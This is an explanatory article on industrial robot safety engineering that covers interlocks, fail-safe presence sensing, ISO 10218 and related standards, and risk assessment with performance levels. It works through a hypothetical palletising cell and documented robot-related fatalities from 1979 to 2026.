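# Robot safety engineering: interlocks, fail-safes and presence sensing

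## What robot safeguards do and who must provide them

Industrial robots are programmable arms that weld, paint, pack and carry in factories and warehouses. Companies had installed more than 4.2 million of them worldwide by 2023, according to the American National Standards Institute (ANSI). Many are strong and fast enough to kill a person, and some have done so since the late 1970s. Robot safety engineering is the part of machine safety that keeps people clear of the moving arm, or makes the arm harmless before they reach it. Engineers developed most of its methods for presses, saws and lifts before robots existed, and several are also used in ordinary kitchens.

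### Basic terms

A hazard is a possible source of injury, harm is the injury itself, and risk combines how severe the harm would be with how likely it is. For example, a pan of boiling water is a hazard, a scald is the harm, and the risk is much higher when a toddler can reach the handle. Engineers distinguish these terms because they often can't remove the hazard (the water has to boil) but can still lower the risk by making people less likely to come into contact with it.

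A safeguard is a guard or protective device that keeps people from a hazard or stops the hazard when they approach. The door of a microwave oven is a guard. The switches in its latch form an interlock, a device that lets a machine run only while a stated condition holds. When someone opens the door, the switches cut the power to the microwave source. After the door closes, the heating does not restart until the cook presses a button. Machine builders call this feature a restart interlock.

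An open lift doorway has no barrier, so lifts rely on presence sensing, the detection of a person or body part by a safety device. Infrared beams cross the doorway, and the doors reopen when an arm or a pram interrupts one. A well-designed sensor of this kind is also fail-safe, which means that foreseeable faults lead to a safe state. If the lamp that sends the beam burns out, the receiver gets no light, just as if a person were standing there, so the doors stay open and the lift is out of service, but nobody is hurt. If the sensor instead gave a signal only when it detected someone, a dead sensor would be indistinguishable from an empty doorway.

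A safety function is a control function whose failure would immediately raise the risk. For example, cutting a microwave's power when the door opens is a safety function. Engineers hold safety functions to a stated level of reliability, which depends on the risk, but can use ordinary electronics for functions such as the clock, whose failure would not raise the risk.

### An example: the palletising cell

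In an invented example, a conveyor at the end of a packing line brings 20-kilogram sacks to a robot arm with a reach of about three metres. The arm grips each sack and stacks it on a pallet. A fence surrounds the robot, and the conveyor passes through the fence in a tunnel too long and too low for anyone to reach the arm that way.

People can enter at two places. Workers use a gate to clear jams, clean and make repairs. Empty pallets come in and full ones leave through a loading opening wide enough for a pallet truck. Opening the gate triggers its interlock, which causes a protective stop (a stop that a safeguard sets off automatically). The loading opening has no door, so a presence-sensing device must detect anyone who walks through it. Emergency stop buttons are beside both entrances, but they only supplement the other safeguards, because a button helps only when somebody notices the danger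 in time and is close enough to press it.

### The order of preference

Engineers apply these measures in a set order. They first try to design the hazard out, then put safeguards around whatever hazard remains, and rely on warnings, training and protective clothing last. For example, if the arm in the palletising cell could crush someone against a building column, moving the robot a metre away from the column removes that hazard. If there is no room to move it, the fence and the gate interlock keep people out of the gap.

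The ranking follows from what each measure needs to work. Eliminating a gap where someone could be trapped removes that danger however tired or hurried the crew is. An interlock has to be present, intact and connected. A sign works only if people read it, remember it and obey it even when the line is behind schedule.

General workplace safety uses a longer list, the "hierarchy of controls", which is, in order: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and protective equipment. Robot standards use the three steps instead, according to *Industrial Robot Systems and Industrial Robot System Safety*, a chapter of the technical manual that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) writes for its inspectors. The order is not absolute, because protective gear can be the best answer to some hazards, such as heat, according to the same chapter.

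### How a robot differs from a press or a saw

A guard around the point where a press closes or a saw cuts protects workers from most of the hazard. A robot arm, however, sweeps a volume much larger than its base, and engineers divide that volume into nested spaces. The maximum space is everything the arm, its tool and its load could reach. The restricted space is the part to which limiting devices, such as mechanical stops, confine the robot, including the distance it travels after a device acts. The operating space is the part the present program uses. A worker who watches the robot for ten minutes sees only the operating space, and can easily mistake a spot just outside it for a safe place to stand.

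The program can also make the robot move in ways the worker has not learned to expect. Some movements are rare; the palletising robot might stack sacks for several minutes and then swing to the far side of the cell to fetch a cardboard sheet. OSHA points out that one program can call another with a different speed, acceleration or position, and that a change in the workpiece can also alter the motion. A small arm is not necessarily safe either. The manual warns that companies can put robots with a payload of only three kilograms to very dangerous uses. A light arm holding a blade would be one example.

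Another difference is that a motionless robot may still be running its program. When the conveyor is empty, the palletising arm waits with its motors powered until a sensor signals the next sack. To someone at the fence, it looks switched off. In one accident that OSHA describes, a worker from a service company cleaned the reflector of a photobeam sensor while the robot was in automatic mode. Once the reflector was clean, the sensor sent the signal that the program needed to continue, and the robot resumed its path and struck the worker.

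Lastly, people sometimes have to work close to a robot while it has power, so a fence alone cannot protect them. Programmers may have to stand within reach of the arm to teach it positions, and some faults show up only when the machine is live.

### Maker, integrator and employer

A robot's maker supplies an arm and a controller but cannot know whether the robot will hold a sack or a welding torch. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the first part of the international safety standard ISO 10218, therefore treats the robot as an incomplete machine. The maker must design the arm and controller safely, tell buyers how to use them, and build in the safety functions that others will later connect to gates and sensors. Nelson Shea (2025), in *Warning! Explicit Content*, counts more than 20 of these functions in the 2025 edition, up from just a few in the 2011 edition. She led the ISO working group on robot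 safety and works for a robot maker, Universal Robots.

The integrator is the company that turns the robot into a working installation. In the palletising cell, the integrator selects the gripper, lays out the fence, fits the gate interlock and chooses the sensor for the loading opening. Before the cell goes into service, the integrator must make sure someone completes and documents a risk assessment, and must pass the results to the employer. OSHA recommends that the affected workers take part in the assessment. It also advises a separate assessment for every installation, even for two identical robots in the same plant, because one may stand beside a wall and the other beside a walkway.

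The employer checks that the delivered cell meets the agreed requirements, and then has to keep it that way through training, written procedures, lockout and repeated checks. Lockout is the practice of cutting a machine's energy sources and locking them off before anyone works on it. In the repeated checks, the employer should confirm that the robot still stops as quickly as it did at installation and that the safeguards are still far enough away. The employer can quickly check the software by comparing checksums, short numbers that the controller computes from its safety settings. If the number has changed since the last inspection, somebody has altered a setting.

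Many employers buy the parts and assemble the cell themselves. Nelson Shea says that the integrator's rules apply to them too, because the requirements cover the work of integration, whatever kind of company does it. OSHA takes the same view.

The duties are clearly divided on paper, but a single accident can involve failures by more than one party. OSHA's list of possible causes for the reflector accident includes insufficient safeguarding, which would be largely the integrator's failure. It also includes servicing during automatic operation and failure to consider lockout, which point to the employer and the service company, so none of the three could have relied on the others alone.

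### ISO 10218 among the machine standards

ISO 10218 follows the same division. Part 1, chiefly for makers, covers the robot, while Part 2, chiefly for integrators, covers the robot application and the robot cell. Nelson Shea explains that an application is the robot together with its tool, workpieces, program and intended use, and that it becomes a cell once safeguards protect people from it. A cell does not need a fence, since scanners, light curtains or the robot's own safety functions may protect people instead. According to ANSI, Part 2 grew from 72 pages to 223 in the 2025 revision. It grew partly because it now states explicitly what careful readers previously had to infer, and partly because it covers new subjects such as cybersecurity.

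Around ISO 10218 stands a family of more general standards, which the notes to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1586* (2023) sort into three types:

| Type | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Concepts and design principles for all machinery | ISO 12100, on risk assessment and risk reduction |
| B | One aspect of safety, or one kind of safeguard, across many machines | ISO 13855, on where to place safeguards; ISO 14119, on interlocks |
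| C | One category of machine | ISO 10218, on industrial robots |

Where a type C standard such as ISO 10218 deviates from a type A or type B standard, the type C standard takes precedence. ISO 10218 still depends on these more general standards. For example, an integrator who fits a light curtain at the loading opening starts with ISO 10218-2 and uses ISO 13855 to calculate how far the curtain must be from the hazard.

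### Legal status in the European Union

European law does not require anyone to follow ISO 10218. The Machinery Directive of 2006 sets essential health and safety requirements and lets the manufacturer decide how to meet them. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal in support of a law. A machine built to such a standard has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

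The European Commission placed both parts of the 2025 edition on the list on 7 September 2026 through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026), which gave them their legal effect. The European standards body CEN had already approved Part 1 as a European standard in January 2025. Some earlier commentary, such as *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), is therefore out of date in describing the new edition as a global document without mandatory regional endorsement. The decision also lists a separate type C standard for palletisers, EN 415-4:2025, so a European integrator would need to check whether it also applies to the palletising cell.

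The Directive and its list of standards lapse on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, takes over. IBF Solutions, a supplier of compliance software, expected in its October 2026 status report, *New Machinery Regulation*, that the Commission would publish a first list under the Regulation before the end of 2026. It expected most of the present standards to reappear there, some with restrictions. A standard would be restricted where it does not meet a requirement added by the Regulation, for instance on protecting control systems against corruption. The Regulation also adds rules for safety components whose behaviour is learned.

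The 2025 edition affects employers indirectly. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* advises companies that use robots to take it into account, because they have a duty to keep up with the state of the art.

### Legal status in the United States

American law has no comparable list. OSHA's web page *Robotics* states that the agency has no specific standard for robotics. Employers must instead follow general rules, including those on machine guarding and lockout. The page refers to industry standards for guidance but stresses that they are not OSHA regulations. Even so, OSHA's manual directs inspectors to review whether an installation follows the national robot standard, R15.06.

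The current edition of that standard is R15.06-2025, from the Association for Advancing Automation, a trade body. Parts 1 and 2 adopt ISO 10218:2025 and replace the 2012 edition. American experts wrote Part 3 to cover what users must do once a cell is installed and running, which the ISO standard does not cover. ANSI gives 29 October 2025 as the publication date for all three parts, although Robotics and Automation News (2026) reported Part 3 as newly available only on 30 January 2026. OSHA's pages still list the 2012 edition, but its manual recommends using the most recent one.

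### Robots outside the standard

ISO 10218 applies to robots in industrial settings. It excludes military and police robots, medical and healthcare robots, consumer products, machines that lift or carry people, and service robots in places open to the public. An arm that stacks sacks behind a fence would therefore no longer be covered if it were used to serve coffee in a station hall. The standard also does not cover the hazards of movement when an arm is mounted on a mobile platform. OSHA notes that designers may apply the principles to other kinds of robot.

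The exclusions reflect the standard's assumption that the people near the machine are adults at work, whom an employer can train and whose tasks an integrator can list in advance. Part 1 covers hazards that arise when people use the robot as intended, or misuse it in ways the maker could reasonably foresee.

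## Assessing the risk: who gets hurt and how reliable a safeguard must be

An integrator listing the tasks in a cell naturally begins with the work the cell was built for, but accident records show that people also step past a rail to clean the floor, wipe a dirty sensor, or stand on a machine to look for a tool they left behind. Anyone assessing a new cell should know these records, because a task missing from the list gets no safeguard.

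### Two early deaths

On 25 January 1979, the automated parts store at a Ford plant in Michigan was not working properly, so Robert Williams, aged 25, went to collect parts by hand. He climbed to the third level of a storage rack, where the arm of a one-ton transfer vehicle crushed him from behind (Posch, 2026, *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*). The machine kept running, and nobody found him for half an hour. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023) describes his death as the country's first robot-related death.

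Another Michigan worker died in July 1984. He was 34, had 15 years of die-casting experience, and was operating a robot that took castings out of a machine, dipped them in a tank and fed them to a press. A safety rail with an interlocked gate stood along two sides of the robot's working area. He got past the rail while the robot was running, perhaps to blow scrap metal off the floor, and the rear end of the robot pinned him against a steel pole. The robot stalled but kept pressing on his chest, and he died five days later. *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot* (1985), a report from the CDC, the US public health agency, called this the first documented case in the United States. Its investigators apparently did not know about the 1979 death.

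Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin (1986) report in *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* that the railing had gaps of 32 and 19 inches (about 81 and 48 centimetres) at its ends, so a person could walk in without touching the gate. The pole was there to stop the arm if it moved erratically, but nobody at the plant had noticed that the back of the robot could trap a person against the pole.

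The investigators thought the man's behaviour may have been the major factor, because his instructors had told him to stay out and his colleagues had warned him. OSHA's manual describes what appears to be the same accident and lists only the inadequate guarding and the position of the pole as possible causes. OSHA's list is more useful to an integrator, who can close a gap or move a pole but can't make every worker heed a warning.

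Sanderson and colleagues also compared the case with four earlier deaths in Japan. They found that in all five, an experienced worker had entered the robot's area to fix what he saw as a problem, and the robot struck him from behind and pushed or crushed him against other equipment. One of the Japanese workers had climbed over a conveyor to remove a defective part. Another died when a colleague started a welding robot without knowing he was still inside.

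### Deaths and injuries since 1992

For later deaths, Layne used the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, in which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics records deaths from injuries at work. The census has no code for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved. He found 41 deaths from 1992 to 2017.

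In 32 of the 41 cases (78%), a robot moving under its own power struck the worker. Stationary robots accounted for 34 deaths (83%) and mobile ones for seven. At least 24 people (59%) died while somebody was maintaining the robot. In 12 of the 17 maintenance cases where the kind of work was recorded, it was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. Workers can easily think these short, unplanned jobs are too small to justify shutting the robot down.

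Severe injuries that people survive tend to differ from fatal ones. *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the reports that American employers send to OSHA after severe injuries. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of these accidents, which caused 66 injuries, mainly amputated fingers and broken bones in the head and torso. The other 23 accidents involved mobile robots and caused 27 injuries, mainly broken bones in the legs and feet. An assessor who had read only about deaths would think of a whole body caught between the robot's arm and a post, and might overlook fingers caught in a gripper. The paper therefore calls for guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot.

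The largest set of cases, and the newest American count, covers mostly minor injuries. Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026), in *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, identified 1,076 claims, 85% of which involved only medical care or at most seven days off work. Contact with objects and equipment accounted for 58% of the claims, and overexertion, such as lifting parts into a machine, for 21%. Falls, slips and trips accounted for 11% of the claims but 30% of the total cost. In at least 202 claims the robot had no power, so an assessment that considered only the moving arm would miss a sizeable share of the injuries.

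### What the counts leave out

All three studies probably missed cases. A keyword search finds a death only if whoever wrote the description used one of the keywords, and Layne thinks he undercounted. The descriptions also vary in detail. They mention maintenance in 8 of the 19 deaths in the first half of his period and in 16 of the 22 in the second half. Maintenance may have become more dangerous, but the increase may also be due to the Bureau allowing much longer descriptions from 2011 onwards.

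A more serious gap is that none of these sources records how many robots were in use or how many hours people spent near them, so nobody can use them to calculate a risk per robot or per hour. Layne's count stayed between seven and nine deaths in each period of five or six years, while annual installations worldwide rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 over roughly the same time. The risk per robot has probably fallen, but the records can't show by how much. Sanderson and colleagues report one of the few early rates, one accident for every 40 robots in Sweden in 1977.

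The Ohio figures have the same gap. Claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed. But they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts. The insurer's data also exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves.

The finding about maintenance still holds fairly well despite these problems. Robots surely spend much less than 59% of their running time under maintenance, so an hour of maintenance is very likely more dangerous than an hour of normal production. Older data also support the finding. Sanderson and colleagues cite a Swedish series of 36 robot injuries, of which 15 happened during repair, programming or setting up, and 14 during normal operation.

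### The steps of an assessment

The assessor first defines the machine's limits, which include its intended use, the space it can reach and reasonably foreseeable misuse. IFA (2017), the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, counts attempts to bypass a safeguard as foreseeable misuse in its guide to ISO 13849-1, the standard on safety-related control systems.

The assessor next lists the tasks in every phase of the machine's life. IFA's list includes commissioning, setting, teaching, loading, removing the product, clearing faults, cleaning and maintenance. OSHA adds tasks that have nothing to do with the robot, such as changing a lamp above the cell. Trivial steps such as collecting tools can be left out. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required every assessment to cover several phases and situations, including teaching, cleaning and unexpected start-up. Hartmann and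 colleagues point out that the 2025 edition replaces that passage with a single requirement to assess the robot according to ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment. The robot standard therefore no longer provides the checklist in one place.

The team then identifies the hazards of each task. A worker who changes the lamp could fall from a ladder, touch a live contact, or be within reach of the arm. The team estimates the risk of each combination of task and hazard from how severe the injury would be, how often and how long people are exposed, and whether they could avoid the harm. It makes these estimates as if the machine had no safeguards yet. Otherwise the team might rate the risk as low because of a fence, and then conclude that the cell did not need the fence.

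The team then chooses measures in order of preference, starting with design. Under OSHA's method, warnings, training and emergency stops cannot be the main measure against any risk the team has rated medium or higher. The measure also has to suit the hazard. IFA gives the example of a light curtain, which is useless against flying debris because it detects people but does not stop objects. If the gripper in the palletising cell could lose a sack in mid-swing, a sensor across the loading opening would not protect someone standing outside it.

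If a measure depends on the control system, the team has to describe the safety function more precisely than "the robot stops when the gate opens." DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the insurers' umbrella organisation, lists what the description should include under the current edition: the event that triggers the function, the reaction that must follow, the time allowed for it, the operating modes in which the function must work, what happens if the power fails, and the conditions for a restart.

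Finally, the team reassesses the risk with the measures in place. It checks whether they have created new hazards, as the pole did in 1984, and whether they make the work harder, since people are more likely to defeat a safeguard that gets in their way. If the remaining risk is too high, the team repeats the process. OSHA wants the team members to sign the result and the employer to watch the tasks being done. If a measure doesn't work, the employer should stop the job, revise the assessment and retrain the workers.

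### The risk graph

The assessment must also establish how reliable each safety function needs to be. ISO 13849-1 provides a decision tree for this, called the risk graph. The answers to three questions, each with two options, determine the required performance level.

Assessors judge the severity of an injury by the usual consequences of that kind of accident. An injury is slight if people normally recover from it, and serious if it is normally irreversible or fatal.

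**Exposure.** IFA counts exposure as frequent if people enter the danger zone more than once every 15 minutes or spend more than a twentieth of the machine's operating time there. Entries by different people count together, so sharing a job among four workers does not lower the score.

The assessor rates avoiding the harm as either possible under certain conditions or scarcely possible. A person with room to move can usually step away from a machine that starts slowly. The assessor may not rely on the control system to prevent the harm, because the rating applies to what happens when that system fails. IFA's example is a pair of rollers that normally turn away from the operator's hand. A fault could reverse them and draw the hand in, so their normal direction does not count as protection.

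The answers combine as follows:

| Severity | Exposure | Avoidance | Required performance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Infrequent | Possible | a |
| Slight | Infrequent | Scarcely possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Possible | b |
| Slight | Frequent | Scarcely possible | c |
| Serious | Infrequent | Possible | c |
| Serious | Infrequent | Scarcely possible | d |
| Serious | Frequent | Possible | d |
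| Serious | Frequent | Scarcely possible | e |

The level in the table starts at a and rises by one grade for frequent exposure, one for poor avoidance and two for serious injury, so severity counts as much as the other two factors together.

The graph normally assumes that the hazardous event will happen sooner or later. If the assessor can show that its probability is low, the required level may drop by one grade. A good accident history on comparable machines can justify this, but IFA requires the new machine's level to be at least as high as theirs. A good accident record on machines with a PL d interlock shows that PL d is good enough, but not that PL c would be, because the interlock may be the reason for the good record.

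### Performance levels as failure rates

Each performance level (PL) corresponds to a range of rates of dangerous failure per hour. A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to act, for example when a switch contact sticks and the robot keeps running after the gate opens. A fault that stops the robot unnecessarily interrupts production but does not count as a dangerous failure. IDEC, a maker of safety switches, describes PL a as a rate from 1 in 100,000 up to 1 in 10,000 per hour of operation. The table's right-hand column converts the rates into the average time between dangerous failures for a machine that runs continuously.

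| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

The long times are averages over many machines and don't predict how long any one switch will last. A thousand cells that each run 8,000 hours a year run eight million hours in all. If their gate interlocks just meet PL d, about eight will fail dangerously every year. At the better end of PL d, fewer than one would. A failure injures someone only if a person enters before anybody discovers the fault. Later sections explain how engineers build circuits that detect their own faults and calculate the level a circuit reaches.

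### Default levels and the emergency stop

Robot integrators do not always need the graph, because ISO 10218 specifies performance levels (PL) itself. The 2011 edition required PL d for safety-related control functions in general. According to IBF Solutions, Part 2 of the 2025 edition instead lists almost every safety function of a robot application with its own default level. The default is PL d for a protective stop and for the function that holds the robot to a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second, and PL c for an emergency stop. A designer can depart from the default, but this requires a more extensive risk assessment and more paperwork.

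The emergency stop has the lower grade because it is needed much less often. A protective stop has to work every time someone opens the gate, and the person walking in relies on it completely. The emergency stop matters only when another safeguard has failed or been defeated.

A better circuit would also add little, because a person still has to notice the danger and press the button. If an emergency stop only just meets PL c and nobody tests it for a year, the chance that it has failed unnoticed by the end of that year is about 2.6%. For one that only just meets PL d, the chance is about 0.9%. Both figures are small compared with the chance that nobody presses the button in time. In the 1984 accident, the operator of the next machine went to look only after he had heard an air hose hissing for 10 to 15 minutes.

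The 2025 edition lists the emergency stop as mandatory despite its lower grade. IFA notes that ISO 12100 classes it as a complementary measure, which by definition needs no particular performance level. However, people expect the button to work when the safeguards have failed, so IFA concludes that the risk assessment should set a level for it.

### Class I and Class II robots

The 2025 edition also relaxes the requirements for very weak robots. A Class I robot has an arm of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons (roughly the weight of a five-kilogram object) and moves at most 250 millimetres per second. A robot that exceeds any of these limits belongs to Class II, and IBF Solutions expects the vast majority of robots to fall into that class. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the robot's safety functions must meet PL b in Class I and PL d in Class II.

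The difference is consistent with the risk graph, which gives a robot that can cause only slight injuries a result two grades lower than one that can kill, if the other answers are the same. However, the class describes only the bare robot. A force of fifty newtons would probably do no harm through a flat rubber pad but could blind someone through a needle, so the integrator still has to assess the whole application.

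### Two tasks in the palletising cell

The palletising robot, with its three-metre reach and 20-kilogram sacks, is far above the Class I limits. A blow from the arm could kill in both tasks below, so the severity is rated serious.

Suppose that in normal loading the robot fills a pallet every 40 minutes. A driver with a pallet truck enters through the loading opening once to fetch the full pallet and again to set down an empty one, staying 45 seconds each time. That averages one entry every 20 minutes and 90 seconds of exposure every 40 minutes, or just under 4% of the time. Both figures are within IFA's limits for infrequent exposure. Avoidance is scarcely possible, because the arm can swing round the stack faster than someone holding a pallet truck can back away. The graph gives PL d for the stop at the loading opening, the same as the default.

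Suppose the company speeds up the line so that a pallet fills every 25 minutes. The driver then enters every 12.5 minutes and is exposed for 6% of the time, which makes exposure frequent and raises the result to PL e. The default would still be PL d, and the integrator could in principle keep to it, but it would be better to change the task. A conveyor that carried pallets in and out would eliminate most of the driver's visits, which is safer than relying on the stop to protect the driver a hundred times a day.

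Suppose sacks jam three times in an eight-hour shift and each jam takes five minutes to clear. The worker spends 15 minutes out of 480 in the cell, or about 3%, so exposure is again infrequent. The worker bends over the conveyor with their back to the robot. When the sack comes free, it may slide onto the sensor that triggers the robot to fetch it, so the worker could start the robot without knowing. Avoidance is therefore scarcely possible, and the graph gives PL d for the gate interlock.

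Both tasks need the same performance level but different safety functions. The driver is inside for less than a minute and stays near the opening. The worker at the conveyor may be out of sight behind a stack of sacks when a colleague closes the gate. Clearing a jam therefore also needs a restart interlock, with a reset button outside the fence where the whole cell is visible, and lockout if the job turns into a repair. The interlock has to stop the conveyor as well as the robot, because moving rollers can draw in a hand.

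When the team reassesses the jam with these measures in place, it should look for hazards that the stop creates. If the gripper holds sacks by suction and the stop cuts off the vacuum, a sack could drop on the worker, so the gripper must keep its hold when the robot stops. The team should also ask why the sacks jam. A wider chute that cut the jams from three a shift to three a month would remove nearly all of the exposure, which no interlock can do.

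### The objection that the scores are subjective

The results look more exact than they are. Assessors can disagree, for example, about whether a person could avoid the arm. One who thinks the driver sees the robot on the way in and can keep clear of it would require only PL c at the loading opening. A disagreement over exposure or avoidance moves the result by one grade, which changes the highest permitted failure rate by a factor of 3 to 10. A disagreement over severity moves it by two grades, or a factor of 10 to about 33. The sharp thresholds add to the problem, as the faster packing line showed. An integrator who wants a cheaper system also has a motive to choose the milder answer.

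Defenders of the method reply that it leaves less room for opinion than this suggests. According to DGUV, the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 uses five factors to judge whether a person could avoid the hazard. Any one of three is enough to make avoidance scarcely possible: a hazard that arises quickly, a lack of space to escape, or a hazard that people can't easily perceive. The other two, unskilled users and complicated operation, count only in combination with another unfavourable factor. The optimistic assessor at the loading opening would have to explain why the arm's speed did not make avoidance scarcely possible. Anyone who lowers a level because the hazardous event is improbable must now justify the decision in writing. The default levels also reduce the room for opinion, because an integrator who adopts them doesn't have to score the risk.

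The reply is convincing on consistency. Written criteria make it easier for a second person to check a score, and where there is doubt they mostly lead to the stricter level. Scorers still need some judgement. For example, the 2023 edition no longer explains how to estimate the probability of a hazardous event, and DGUV can only refer readers back to the previous edition.

Better scoring rules also don't help with a hazard that nobody has listed. At the Michigan die-casting plant, an assessor could have scored the front of the robot perfectly and still missed the gap behind it. The best way to prevent such omissions is to involve the people who clear the jams and clean the floor, and to watch them do these jobs once the cell is running.

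## Fences, interlocked gates and work inside the cell

A fence keeps people away from a robot only if they cannot get over, under, through or round it. In the 1984 Michigan accident, the worker got in through gaps at the ends of the railing without touching the gate. A fence with no opening would be safest, but IDEC's *Group safety standard ISO14119:2013* points out that this is unrealistic for machines that people have to load, clean and set up. Part of the fence therefore has to open, and an interlock on that part has to stop the robot.

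### What happens when the gate opens

Suppose a sack jams in the palletising cell and a worker opens the gate. A metal tongue on the gate slides out of a switch on the frame, and rigid parts inside the switch force the electrical contacts apart. This mechanism, called direct opening action, does not rely on a spring, so the contacts separate even if they have stuck together. This cuts the current through the safety circuit, and the control system then stops the robot and the conveyor. A broken wire would cut the same current and stop the robot too.

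The worker frees the sack, leaves the cell and closes the gate. The contacts close again, but the restart interlock keeps the robot stopped until someone presses a reset button. ISO 13849-1 requires this button to be a separate, hand-operated device that works only when all the safeguards are in order. The reset must not start any movement. It only makes the control system ready to accept a separate start command. The reset takes effect when the person releases the button, not when they press it, so a button that sticks down cannot keep resetting the cell.

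### Types of interlock

In the current edition of ISO 14119, the standard on interlocks, ISO (2024) sorts the devices into five types:

| Type | How the gate operates the device | Coded? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By touch | No | Switch on a hinge |
| 2 | By touch | Yes | Switch with a shaped tongue |
| 3 | Without touch | No | Proximity switch |
| 4 | Without touch | Yes | Switch that reads a radio tag |
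| 5 | Through a key that people carry between locks | Keys match particular locks | Trapped-key system |

A coded switch responds only to a matching part, such as a tongue of a certain shape or a radio tag with a certain number. An uncoded switch also responds to other objects, so it is easier to defeat. Low-level coding offers up to nine different codes, medium-level coding 10 to 1,000, and high-level coding more than 1,000. In a large plant with thirty gates and only nine codes, at least four gates must share the same code, and the part from any one of them would operate the switches on the others.

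Dust also affects the choice of switch. It can get into the slot of a tongue switch, so IDEC advises fitting a cover or mounting the switch to keep dust out. In a plant that packs flour or cement, a sealed non-contact switch may be better. However, it has no contacts for the gate to force apart, so its reliability depends on electronics that detect their own faults. Any type of switch should require a tool to loosen and should not serve as a doorstop unless its maker allows it.

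### When the gate must stay locked

A robot takes time to stop, and a person who opens the gate may reach it first. IDEC explains that whether a gate needs a lock depends on two times. The access time runs from the opening of the gate until the person reaches the hazard, and the stopping time runs from the stop command until the hazard has ended. If the stopping time is shorter than the access time, the gate needs no lock. Otherwise it must stay locked until the hazard has ended. IDEC was explaining the 2013 edition of the ISO standard, but the edition that replaced it, *Safety of machinery* (2024), still has designers use these two times to choose a lock.

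Suppose the palletising arm can reach to within 1.5 metres of the gate, and a worker in a hurry covers 1.6 metres per second. The access time is about 0.94 seconds. If the arm stops within 0.6 seconds, an interlock without a lock is enough. If a fully loaded arm at top speed needs 1.2 seconds, the worker could be within its reach for about a quarter of a second while it is still moving. The integrator must then either lock the gate or place it more than 1.92 metres from the nearest point the arm can reach.

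To enter through a locked gate, the worker presses a request button. The control system stops the robot, then releases the lock only once it detects that the hazardous movement has ended. IDEC calls this conditional unlocking. In unconditional unlocking, the worker can start to release the lock at any time, but releasing it takes longer than the robot needs to stop. A bolt that takes many turns to unscrew would work this way.

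The robot may start only when the gate is closed and locked. If the gate were closed but not locked, someone could open it while the arm was moving at full speed. Closing and locking the gate must not by itself start the robot.

The lock also has to hold during a power failure, when machinery may still be coasting. IDEC accepts two designs. In one, a spring pushes the bolt into place and an electromagnet withdraws it. In the other, the bolt needs power to move in either direction. A lock that opens when the power fails is suitable only for protecting production from interruptions. IDEC also warns that makers rate a lock's strength under a slow, steady pull, and that repeated slamming can damage a lock even if the forces stay below that rating.

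### Getting out of a locked cell

If a gate is large enough to walk through, its lock can trap someone inside. IDEC describes three additional releases. An escape release opens the lock from inside, an emergency release lets a rescuer open it from outside, and an auxiliary release opens it from outside when the lock itself has failed. A lock engaged by a spring stays shut during a power failure, so the escape release needs to work by hand.

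An escape release helps only a person who can get to the gate. If the robot starts while someone is in the far corner of the cell, the arm may be between that person and the gate. The integrator must also prevent the robot from starting while anyone is inside.

### Trapped-key systems

A trapped-key system makes it impossible to enter before the machine is safe, or to restart it before everyone holding a key has come out. ISO defines it as at least two locking devices that work together through the transfer of a key. In the palletising cell it could work like this:

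1. The worker turns a key in the switch that supplies the robot's power. The key comes out only when the power is off.
2. The worker puts this key into the lock on the gate, which releases a second key, called the personnel key.
3. Taking out the personnel key traps the power key and unlocks the gate. The worker carries the personnel key into the cell.
4. Afterwards the worker closes the gate and puts the personnel key back. This frees the power key, which the worker returns to the power switch.

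Nobody can restore the power while the worker has the personnel key. If several people have to go in, a key exchange unit can hold the power key and issue each person a separate key. It releases the power key only when all the others are back. For a machine that takes time to stop, a lock can hold the first key for a fixed period. Opening the gate does not have to trigger a stop in such a system, because the machine stops before anyone can open it.

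The system depends on the plant controlling its keys. ISO counts uncontrolled spare keys and master keys among the readily available objects people use to defeat interlocks.

### The death at Ottogi SF

Just before noon on 21 September 2026, a palletising robot crushed a contract worker in his forties at the Ottogi SF food plant in Goseong, South Korea. He died four days later. NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026) gives the sequence of events from the company's disclosure. Two workers had entered the robot's working area to check a fault. One finished and left, thought the other had left too, and pressed the reset button. The robot restarted and caught the second man between its arm and a pallet.

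Press accounts differ on what he was doing. 설 (2026), in *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망*, reports that the robot developed the fault during a trial of stacking goods for export. Staff dealt with it and told the workers to leave, but the man was still tidying products on the pallet. In both accounts, the robot restarted because nobody realised he was inside. At the end of September the police and the labour ministry were still investigating.

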